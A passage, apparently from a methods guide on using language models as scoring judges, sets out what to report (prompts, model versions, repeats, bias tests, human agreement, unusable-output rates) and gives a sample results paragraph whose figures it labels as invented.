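Kishore's checklist fits rubric scores better. It covers the full rubric and all prompt wordings, exact model versions and access dates, temperature, the number of repeats, every variance with its interval, agreement with people, and tests for bias. The bias tests matter because Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated scores, and none of the reliability or agreement checks revealed it. It appeared only when the gap between LLM and human scores was regressed on text length. Zhu would also report how much the items vary in quality, because readers can't interpret a reliability coefficient without knowing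 this.

The checklist also includes the rate of unusable outputs, which researchers can easily overlook. A later version of *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* describes a run in which the program rejected 211 of 612 verdicts because the judge had wrapped them in formatting marks. It rejected 188 of 306 under one prompt and 23 of 306 under the other, so silently dropping them would have left two very different samples.

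### A results paragraph for the health judge

The following paragraph uses invented results and the design with three models and six orders. It reports only a difference between averages, because the checks don't support claims about single replies or absolute quality.

> Three models scored two chatbots' replies to 200 health questions for accuracy, from 1 to 10. Each model scored every reply twice, and the six requests for each reply listed the criteria in different orders. The appendix gives the prompts, model versions, dates and settings. Chatbot A averaged 0.42 points more than chatbot B (95% interval 0.20 to 0.64, for these three models). A led by 0.31, 0.38 and 0.57 points in the three models' separate scores. In a pilot with 50 replies, the mean of six scores had a reliability of 0.86 for comparing replies and a standard error of 0.58 points, so we do not interpret differences between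 single replies. Adding an irrelevant paragraph to the prompt shifted the average score by 0.10 points (90% interval −0.04 to 0.24), within the 0.3-point margin we had set in advance. Scores fell by at least half a point after 71 of 100 edits that introduced a medical error, so the models miss some errors. Scores moved by at least half a point after 9 of 100 neutral edits. Two clinicians scored 60 of the replies. Their scores averaged 0.8 points higher than the models', so we do not claim that either chatbot meets or misses an absolute standard. The clinicians rated A higher by 0.3 points, but the 95% interval (−0.3 to 0.9) includes zero. We conclude that these three models rate A's replies to questions like these as more accurate on average. This is some evidence that A's replies are more accurate, but the models may share a preference for A's style that our checks did not detect.
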